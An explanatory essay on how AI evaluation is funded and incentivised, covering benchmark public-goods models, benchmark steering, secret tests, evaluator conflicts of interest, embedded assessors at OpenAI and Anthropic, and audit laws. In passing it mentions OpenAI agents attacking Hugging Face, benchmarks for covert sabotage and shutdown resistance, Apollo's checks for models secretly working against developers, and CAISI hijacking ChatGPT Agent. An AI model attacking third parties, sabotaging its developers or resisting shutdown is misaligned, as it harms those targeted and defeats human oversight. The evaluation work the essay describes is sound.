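An evaluator who commissions a secret test pays the whole cost, but many others can use the result. A regulator can use it to decide whether a system needs safeguards, and a hospital to choose between two products. Neither has to pay the evaluator, and using a published score doesn't use it up. Economists call something with these two properties a public good and expect private producers to supply too little of it.

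The severity of the shortfall depends on appropriability, the share of a product's social value that its maker can capture. Esposito and Zhang built a mathematical model of benchmarks around this share. Unlike standard public goods such as street lights, benchmarks lose value as AI improves, and the companies whose systems they rank have reason to influence them.

### How a benchmark loses value

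In the model, an AI system has a true quality *q* that outsiders can't see. They see only its score:

score = *q* + bias + noise / *B*

*B* is the benchmark's validity, which depends on how well its items distinguish the leading systems. Halving *B* doubles the typical random error. The bias is error that consistently pushes a score in one direction, such as from leaked answers.

Each item adds to *B* according to its discriminating power:

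*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and *c* is the frontier, the capability of the best systems. The number *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item has leaked or how well developers have learned to train for it. The function φ is highest when θ equals *c* and falls as an item gets too easy or too hard for the leading systems. Suppose an item starts with a power of 1. If the frontier moves far enough past it to halve φ, and leaks raise *z* to 0.4, its power drops to 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

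Makers can add new items to make up for the loss. If a benchmark loses 10% of its validity each month and new items add 1 unit a month, validity settles at 10 units, where the loss equals the gain. If the monthly loss rises to 20%, validity settles at 5 units unless the maker doubles the additions.

Each replacement test also costs more than the last because it has to challenge stronger systems. Esposito and Zhang assume that this cost rises faster and faster as tests get harder, but the pay gap at micro1 is only indirect evidence for that.

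### Why a private maker stops early

Let *I* be the investment in a benchmark's validity, *V* its value to society and *C* the cost. Society does best when the last unit of investment adds exactly as much value as it costs:

*V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*)

The first term is the value of slightly more validity, the second is how much validity an extra unit of investment buys, and the right-hand side is the cost of that unit. A private maker captures only a share α of the value, so it stops when

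α × *V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*)

If α is less than 1, the maker invests too little. Suppose the value to society is 100·ln(*I*) and the cost is *I*²/2. An extra unit of investment then adds 100/*I* in value and costs *I*, so the best investment for society is 10. A maker with an α of 0.25 gains only 25/*I* from an extra unit, so it invests 5. This lowers society's net benefit from about 180 to 148, but investing 10 would cut the maker's own profit from about 28 to 8.

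| Share the maker captures (α) | Investment | Net benefit to society | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 180 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 171 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 148 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 110 | 70 |

A funder could correct this by paying 75% of the maker's costs. The maker would then choose 10, and the funder would pay 37.5 of the total cost of 50.

Start-up costs can make the problem worse. If the maker had to spend 30 before the test worked, a maker with an α of 0.25 would lose money at any level of investment and wouldn't start. Yet society would have gained 150 from the best version of the test.

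Esposito and Zhang argue that the incentive problem gets worse as AI improves, because good evaluation becomes more valuable and more expensive. In this example, only the rise in value makes it worse. If the cost doubles to *I*², society's best investment falls to 7.1 and the maker's choice to 3.5, but the loss from underinvestment is still 32. If the value doubles instead, the loss doubles to 64. Other formulas would give different results, but the example shows that a higher cost can reduce testing without worsening the incentive problem.

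### Is there really a shortage?

The model shows how a shortage could arise, but it doesn't prove that one exists, because underinvestment follows directly from the assumption that α is below 1. Esposito and Zhang list the actual value of α as an open question. The loss depends heavily on that value, and at an α of 0.9 the loss in the example is only 0.3.

Makers also get gains such as publicity, customers and influence, which aren't a share of the benefit to society. If these were worth 7.5 per unit of investment, the maker with an α of 0.25 would invest exactly 10. If they were worth more, it would invest too much.

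Some companies seem to earn money from public tests indirectly. Vals AI's public benchmarks help convince businesses that its scoring reflects real work, so that they will buy private tests, according to Sacra's *Public Benchmarks Enable Private Evaluations*. Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' blind votes, also uses its public traffic to sell private evaluations, and Surge AI publishes benchmarks connected to its data business. But Sacra's *Vals AI Benchmark Fragmentation Risk* warns that a growing number of competing benchmarks makes it harder to turn readers into customers. These are an investment researcher's interpretations of business strategy, and they don't measure how much a benchmark earns.

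Developers also test to improve their own products. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations mentioned in 75 system cards and found that 68%, or about 350, were internal. The count leaves out tests that developers kept secret and doesn't compare the cost or quality of those it includes. Still, it suggests that developers run many internal tests.

Esposito and Zhang think much of this private work is wasteful, since companies repeat each other's efforts without building up a shared stock of tests. In the example, ten companies that each built their own test at an investment level of 5 would spend 125 in total. One shared test at a level of 10 would be better and cost 50. But they say that evaluation data from one company's use of AI doesn't easily carry over to another's. If that is right, a shared test could replace only some of the private ones.

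Tests are more likely to be scarce where the results would mainly help outsiders and might embarrass the developer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reporting was weak on subjects where bad results could damage their reputation or attract regulators. Developers scored close to zero for reporting on the environment, privacy and labour. They may have run tests they didn't report, though, and incentives weren't the only problem. One interviewee from a company said there were no meaningful evaluations for most social impacts, and another from a non-profit mentioned a lack of research staff.

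Public tests of dangerous abilities also look scarce. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared existing benchmarks with 13 capabilities listed in the European Union's code of practice for AI. It found 31 questions on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none on self-replication or AI research.

Specialised benchmarks have since filled some of these gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identified 40 main benchmarks of how safely agents behave. Six of them mostly test autonomy and control, such as self-replication, covert sabotage and resistance to being shut down.

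Neither count shows how many tests would be enough. The pattern fits the public-goods argument, but it would also appear if dangerous behaviour were harder to test.

### How companies gain by steering a test

Influence over a benchmark can bring its maker a private benefit while making the test worse. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company can spend effort to give more weight to items that favour its own system:

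new weight = old weight + λ × influence effort × company's advantage on the item

The number λ measures how easily companies can influence the design. A company gains more from influencing it when λ is larger and when a higher score is worth more to the company.

Suppose half of a benchmark tests coding and half tests law. Company A scores 80 in coding and 60 in law, and company B scores the reverse, so both get 70 overall. If A persuades the benchmark's maker to raise the weight of coding to 60%, A gets 72 and B gets 68, although neither system has changed. This example fills in a step missing from Esposito and Zhang's equations, which do not show how a changed weight raises a particular company's score.

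A company can get this effect without changing the weights. Esposito and Zhang think the choice of items matters more, including which kinds of failure to leave out and when to retire a test.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that test makers and developers might collude, but also that the choice of test items can distort a comparison by accident. If two systems each solve half of a large set of tasks, a test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails would score them 100% and 0%, though they are equally able. The same bias put the models used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam at a disadvantage against later models.

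The incentive to steer a benchmark depends on how much a score is worth. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites research showing that systems that rank higher on leaderboards are more widely adopted. This doesn't prove that rank itself brings in customers, because a better system should both rank higher and sell more.

Even a benchmark that nobody has manipulated affects what companies build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models how a shared leaderboard can lead competing developers to invest in the same abilities. It also discusses earlier work by Donahue and Raghavan, who found that ranking AI systems by how often they win can make them more alike, while a weighted version of that ranking can encourage them to specialise. A company that steers a popular benchmark may therefore change its rivals' research as well as its own score.

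### A simulated market

Outsiders can't observe most of what this theory describes, including a system's true quality and a developer's research plans. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which they could set and measure both. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, a media outlet and 51 groups of consumers. Its AI systems have six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as agents.

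Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing about a month. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator publishes scores. Consumers then choose systems partly by those scores, but their satisfaction depends on the systems' true abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others.

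To test whether keeping benchmarks private would bring scores closer to satisfaction, the researchers compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were private. In the private market, they also changed how much each benchmark rewarded each ability, to represent how a hidden test can differ from its public version.

With Claude making the decisions, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten benchmarks and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical reasoning result shows how a private test can mislead. That benchmark mainly measures knowledge, but developers had invested more in reasoning because the full set of benchmarks rewards it more. The private version gave reasoning extra weight, and scores rose, but consumers who needed medical knowledge were no better off.

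Hiding the tests without changing the weights had no consistent effect. Each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. In the runs with fixed rules, 93–96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and very little from developers changing their behaviour. The simulation therefore gives stronger evidence that a hidden test can measure the wrong thing than that hiding a test improves incentives.

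In a smaller experiment, the evaluator earned money from the developers it ranked. Developers could pay to submit up to ten versions of a system, keep the best score, and get early information about new benchmarks. If ten versions differ only by normally distributed noise, luck alone will put the best score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Dave and colleagues based this part on Meta's private testing of 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

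The gap between score and satisfaction widened slightly in both runs that used Claude. Market concentration fell in those two runs but tended to rise in 30 runs with fixed rules, so the wider effects of selling submissions remain unclear.

Dave and colleagues stress that their simulation "predicts no real market." They chose the abilities, the benchmark weights and what consumers need, and some results depend on those choices. For example, when they measured satisfaction only among consumers who cared most about safety, 4 of the 13 benchmarks switched between shrinking and widening. The simulation also leaves out developers' internal tests. In the main experiment, benchmarks appear on a fixed schedule, so the experiment can't show whether their makers invest too little in them.

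### Keeping developers guessing

Keeping developers from knowing what a test will cover might still improve incentives. Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. The evaluator wants AI systems to do well on every task that matters to society, but knows only some of those tasks. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer builds a system to get the best score, and then the evaluator runs the test.

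If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such test, there is some set of socially important tasks for which the developer's best choice differs from society's. The proof shows that a fixed public test can fail, but not how often or how badly real ones do.

Their alternative is to draw a task at random from a hidden set. Suppose the evaluator has tests for four abilities, but the developer thinks the evaluator might test any of ten. The developer trains for only four if the evaluator publishes them, but has reason to train for all ten if the evaluator keeps them secret, including six that the evaluator can't measure.

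The benefit depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss to society, based on the distance between what the developer expects the test to cover and what actually matters. If scores and this distance both run from 0 to 1, the limit is four times the distance, so at a distance of 0.1 society loses at most 0.4. At 0.25 or more, the limit adds no information because the loss can never exceed 1.

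A score from one random task is also very noisy. Using eight tasks cuts the typical error by almost two-thirds, but the developer then learns more from each round about what the evaluator tests. Suppose there are 400 possible tasks and the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which ones matter. The theorem limits the loss to about 0.1 after ten rounds of one task each, and to 0.67 after ten rounds of eight.

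The evaluator can offset these leaks by using evidence such as user complaints and accident reports to find what its tests miss, then adding tasks to fill the gaps. Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation that used 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro to estimate eight underlying skills. The evaluator started with tests for only four of these skills. When it didn't fill the gaps, the loss to society kept growing over 200 rounds. When it did, the loss peaked and then fell, and it fell further when the evaluator filled them faster.

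The researchers used real answers but simulated the developer's behaviour. Their theorems show what a developer would do if it acted as they assume, but not whether a real company would train more broadly because a test was secret. A company might instead guess which tasks the test was likely to include, or decide that the score wasn't worth the extra cost.

The method also gives the evaluator no new way to recover its costs. Truong and colleagues assume an evaluator that wants what is best for society and don't include the cost of adding tasks. In practice, the work of adding tasks may be scarcer than the tests themselves. They note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

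## Who pays independent evaluators, and what the money comes with

Few independent evaluators can cover their costs with income from testing, so they rely on donors, developers, customers, investors or governments. Even an evaluator that refuses a developer's money may depend on that developer for access to the model, computing power and enough time to run a test.

### Donors

Donors can pay for tests that have no buyer. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, credits safety-minded donors with sustaining evaluators in the field's early days and letting them look for dangers that customers have little reason to worry about yet. But he thinks the attention evaluators get pushes them towards the wrong tests.

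A finding that a new model can do something frightening spreads easily among journalists, company founders and social media users. Leicht argues that the headline is almost as good if the model does it in 1% of runs as in 50%, so evaluators get little credit for working out how often it happens. Working out the rate also takes more runs. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but estimating the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500.

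Developers can gain from alarming results too, because evidence that a model can hack or scheme is also evidence that it is powerful. They also choose which results to feature in a system card. Leicht fears that people will get used to alarming findings that never delay a release, and then ignore a serious one. He wants evaluators to report more on what models tend to do, and someone to turn the results into a clear recommendation about whether to release the model.

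Leicht was writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, and he gives no data on how donors or journalists respond to different findings. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack only partly fits his argument. CNBC describes the report as raising METR's profile, even though it was about what OpenAI's agents had done rather than what they were capable of. However, the agents had attacked a real company, which made the findings much easier to report than the same behaviour in a laboratory.

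Shared donors also create a political problem. Many prominent evaluators get money from the same sources as the policy groups that campaign for evaluation requirements, so opponents can accuse those groups of trying to create work for evaluators their own donors fund. Leicht would turn evaluators into ordinary businesses and let governments and civil society groups decide which tests to order. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that donors may own stakes in AI companies. He argues that AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed its four days with Astra, allows those stakes to go undisclosed.

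A more basic objection is that donations may not lead to any extra testing. *What's the deal with evals*, a forum post, cites the rule "never ask a philanthropist for something capitalism gives you for free". If a developer would have written the test anyway, a donor who pays for it only saves the developer money. The post also warns that any chart on which models score badly gives developers a new target. One commenter suspected that funders like evaluations partly because they can point to a finished product and stay on good terms with AI companies.

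The post partly accepts the case for donations, which is that good measurement gives policymakers firmer evidence than impressions. A developer's private test can't do this if outsiders can't check it. Another commenter, who had built eight evaluations without funding, replied that the danger of setting targets depends on the test, because a model becomes more dangerous as it gets better at deceiving others but safer if it gets better at resisting disinformation or stops making things up. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about targets, but a weaker argument that donors are needed, since customers also dislike models that make things up.

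Donors' money therefore probably makes the most difference in areas where developers would rather not publish information, such as privacy or the environment, and the least in testing abilities that developers want to advertise. Mathematics is one such ability, and OpenAI paid for a hard test of it.

### FrontierMath and its owner

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded the pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has all the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

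For a while, almost nobody outside the two organisations knew this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and asked for it before announcing the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI agreed only shortly before it presented its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, but did not say who owned the problems or who could see them.

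The LessWrong user meemi drew attention to this and reported that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided ordinary online tools to keep their problems secret. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but had not named the company or told everyone. He called this a mistake. The contract kept Epoch from naming OpenAI, but Epoch later acknowledged that it could have told every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company.

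Contributors and readers then argued about what OpenAI could do with the problems. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train on them. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders might be unable to check it and people often train on data without noticing. Others worried more that OpenAI would test many small experimental models on the problems to decide which designs to pursue. This would not break a promise about training, and rival developers could not do the same. OpenAI could therefore have gained from owning the benchmark even if o3's score was legitimate. Epoch's lead mathematician believed it was, but said Epoch had not yet verified OpenAI's claim of 25%.

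The 50 problems with withheld solutions let Epoch check such claims only roughly. If a model can solve 25% of problems like these, its score on the 50 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the difference between that score and its score on the other 250 has a standard error of about 7. OpenAI would have needed an unfair advantage of around 13 points for the gap to stand out clearly from chance. OpenAI also receives the statements of the 50 problems, so it could in principle pay its own mathematicians to solve them.

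Epoch has promised to tell future contributors about sponsors and data access before they start. That addresses the secrecy, but a sponsor that owns a test can still use it to guide its own research. FrontierMath supports the donors' critics in one respect, since a developer was willing to pay for a hard test of an ability it wanted to improve. But if a donor had paid instead, Epoch could have kept the problems from every developer.

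### Evaluators who refuse fees

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or their employees, and it took none from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Its other ties to the companies are harder to avoid. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that working with unreleased models and getting free computing give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also worked in a building that housed some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

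Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they assess. Bak-Coleman reports that one member of the METR team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there at the time. METR could still correctly answer no to the AEF-1 question about whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor during the assessment. He also points to a former OpenAI consultant who later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce, a non-profit evaluator. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

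None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. But asking evaluators to declare recent jobs and current job talks would take little effort and would let readers judge for themselves. Excluding everyone with such ties would be harder. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

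Refusing fees also means that someone else has to pay for the evaluation. Six people working for four months at $200,000 a year, the salary Epoch advertised for a project lead, cost $400,000 before other expenses. That is a small sum for a large developer, but a non-profit has to raise it from donors, who then pay to assess a company that could easily afford the assessment itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

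In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly followed, promising evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had been giving outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. But some risks depend on how a company uses and supervises its models internally, which a tester with access only to the model can't see. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

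Anthropic pays directly for evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said it was paying them directly because the work was urgent, and that it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and NPR found that the companies did not address this possible conflict of interest in their press releases.

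Days after that announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer, pay that does not depend on their findings, and funding they could rely on after an unflattering report. Accenture would fail the condition on other business if its work promoting Anthropic's tools counts as significant.

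OpenAI did not name its assessors until 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects many of the terms, which differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
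| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of an evaluator's terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's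 board gets the full report. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics thought OpenAI had gone back on Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

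The terms are still better than those for some earlier access. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Zvi welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Giving them more time on the same terms would not add that check.

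### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to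 Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter covered, and said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they did not specify what the three researchers had shared or with whom.

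Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right, but the dismissals could make assessments harder either way. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably tell an embedded assessor less, and Von Arx says assessors need employees to point out what they have missed. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would pull back from outside oversight. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and the other three assessors the following month, so it did not abandon outside oversight, but Korbak saw the limited access as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise.

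### Customers and investors

Customers pay for evaluation when it helps them make a decision. A law firm might pay Vals AI to find out which model handles contracts best, but it has much less reason to pay to find out whether the same model could help someone make a weapon. Leicht expects this market to support tests of a fairly narrow set of abilities and risks without help from donors or the state.

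A hospital choosing a model wants an accurate evaluation, but a developer that commissions a test of its own model may prefer a flattering one. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Leicht's plan to turn evaluators into ordinary businesses would therefore replace one conflict of interest with another if the customer is a developer.

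An evaluator might be harsher on a company if a competitor has a stake in the evaluator, and more lenient if the company it is assessing might buy it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not prevent the assessment. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

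American heart associations have a stricter rule for experts who write medical guidelines. Someone with financial ties to the maker of a competing drug can discuss the relevant recommendations but can't vote on them. An evaluator could similarly let a specialist with a conflict of interest run tests while others decide what the report concludes.

Insurers would be more useful customers, because they lose money when a test misses a danger. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that insurers could charge developers less if their systems have passed a credible assessment. They add that this is difficult because an AI failure, unlike a car accident, might affect many countries at once, and because developers have less reason to buy insurance unless the law makes them liable for the damage.

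### Public testers and a shared fund

Government testers don't need a developer's fee, so a harsh finding does not directly threaten their income. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that year. Combining these with an attack on the AI agent itself let CAISI take control about half the time. But OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and UK AISI are voluntary, so public money does not guarantee access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal requirements would change this. Government testers also follow their governments' priorities. CAISI has tested OpenAI's models for abilities relevant to national security, such as hacking and biology, leaving issues such as privacy and labour to others.

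Companies have long paid their own financial auditors. Koivula and Tlaie cite research showing that this systematically biases auditors towards findings that suit management. Their main example is the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic have a similar structure, though that is not evidence of poor work. The comparison with auditing applies less well to evaluators who refuse fees, because the main thing they can lose is access.

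One partial remedy is to make companies change their assessors regularly, as listed companies in Britain must do with auditors. Suppose a contract is worth $2 million a year and there is a 50% chance that the client will end it after a harsh report. That report costs the assessor $4 million on average if the contract has four years left, but only $1 million if it has one. Regular changes therefore leave assessors with less to lose, but they may also mean that assessors know the company less well.

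Koivula and Tlaie propose taking the choice of assessor away from developers. Companies would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which they consider similar to the average audit fee of a large American company.

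How much the fund would raise depends mainly on what counts as AI development. A contribution of 0.05% of all the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 would raise about $360 million, almost twice the $200 million in recorded evaluation funding. If only a tenth of that spending counted, the fund would raise $36 million, about half of METR's recent commitments. Koivula and Tlaie propose the fund as an industry initiative, so it would become a levy only if a government made payment compulsory.

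One proposed model for a voluntary fund is TÜV, the German inspection system, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. They had a strong reason to want a strict inspector, because an explosion could destroy their own buildings. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its system causes, which makes a voluntary fund less likely to get enough money.

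### Mandatory audits and the voluntary accord

Governments can also require developers to pay for assessments. Illinois' SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, does this for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which has published its own framework for AI audits, endorsed the bill. Opponents could easily use that link as Leicht predicted, whether or not the institute gains from the law.

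California has focused on who may check AI companies. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that creates a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Under the approach that Fathom promotes, governments would license verification organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Licensing could exclude weak or compromised auditors, but it doesn't by itself fund the rest.

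A national audit requirement has been proposed but not enacted. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require larger frontier developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to Hashim in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. OpenAI says it supports the bill's section on verification organisations and would prefer federal rules to state ones.

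The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Executives from six companies signed the one-page document, which encourages them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The question of who should fund the evaluators remained open. The accord may have had some influence, because OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before anyone signed the accord.

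These arrangements do not all add money to the field.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Likely effect on total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI and Transluce agree | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Small increase, mainly in computing |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Increase, unless it replaces internal tests |
| Shared fund | The fund | Developers | Increase if payments exceed what developers would have spent anyway |
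| Public institutes | Government | Taxpayers | Increase when budgets grow |
| Illinois audits | Developers | Developers | Increase from 2028 |
| California's registry | Not settled by registration | Not settled by registration | No direct increase |
| White House accord | Developers | Not settled | Uncertain |

Illinois' law is the most dependable source of new money, because developers above the threshold can't decide to stop paying. But the law lets developers choose their own auditors, as in financial auditing. No government has adopted a compulsory shared fund, which would raise money without giving developers that choice.

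More spending on audits also might not produce many more tests. Auditors and evaluators need some of the same experts, whom METR already struggles to recruit. A compliance audit checks whether a company has followed its rules, and those rules may not require new tests when the old ones become too easy. A developer could pass its audit while relying on a test for dangerous abilities that had become too easy for its models a year earlier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

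## Publication, prestige and pay for evaluation researchers

METR has the money to hire more researchers but has struggled to find them, possibly because evaluation work offers too little of what researchers want, which is publications, the respect of their peers and good pay. A job can offer plenty of one and little of another. A new benchmark now has about the same chance of acceptance at a leading AI conference as any other paper, but researchers get much less credit for checking or repairing an existing one. Pay varies greatly between employers.

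### A separate track for benchmarks

AI researchers publish much of their work at peer-reviewed conferences. One of the largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), with about 26,000 people registered in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). Until 2021, it published very little about testing. Vanschoren and Yeung, in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, counted fewer than five accepted papers a year that proposed new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. Fifteen papers would be less than 1% of the 1,899 it accepted in 2020.

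Vanschoren and Yeung partly blamed the reviewing rules. Reviewers were not supposed to know who wrote a paper, which is hard to arrange when a dataset is on its makers' own website. The guidelines suited papers about algorithms and omitted checks that a dataset needs, such as how its makers collected the data and whether it will stay available. Researchers also had a reason to keep using a few famous datasets, because a record score on one helped get a paper accepted.

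The new NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track had its own rules and accepted 174 of 484 submissions in its first year (Vanschoren and Yeung, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, 2021). Later figures for the track come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), which gives no acceptance rate for 2025. The main-track figures come from Paper Copilot's *nips statistics* and, for 2025, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

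| Year | Submissions to the benchmarks track | Accepted | Submissions to the main track | Accepted | Benchmarks track's share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 36% | 9,122 | 25.6% | 5.0% |
| 2023 | 987 | Not given | 12,345 | 26.1% | 7.4% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 25.3% | 15,671 | 25.8% | 10.4% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | Not given | 21,575 | 24.5% | 8.5% |

NeurIPS accepted benchmark papers at a higher rate than other papers in 2021 and at almost the same rate in 2024, after the organisers had deliberately brought the standards of the benchmark and main tracks closer together. These rates make it hard to argue that NeurIPS turns benchmark papers away, though they don't prove equal treatment, since the benchmark papers may have been better or worse on average.

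Submissions to the track quadrupled between 2021 and 2025, while main-track submissions rose by a factor of 2.4. In 2025, however, submissions to the track grew by only 10%, compared with 38% for the main track. The organisers saw this as a sign that the track was stabilising. The slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that interest in evaluation had weakened, because authors can also send evaluation papers to the main track or other conferences.

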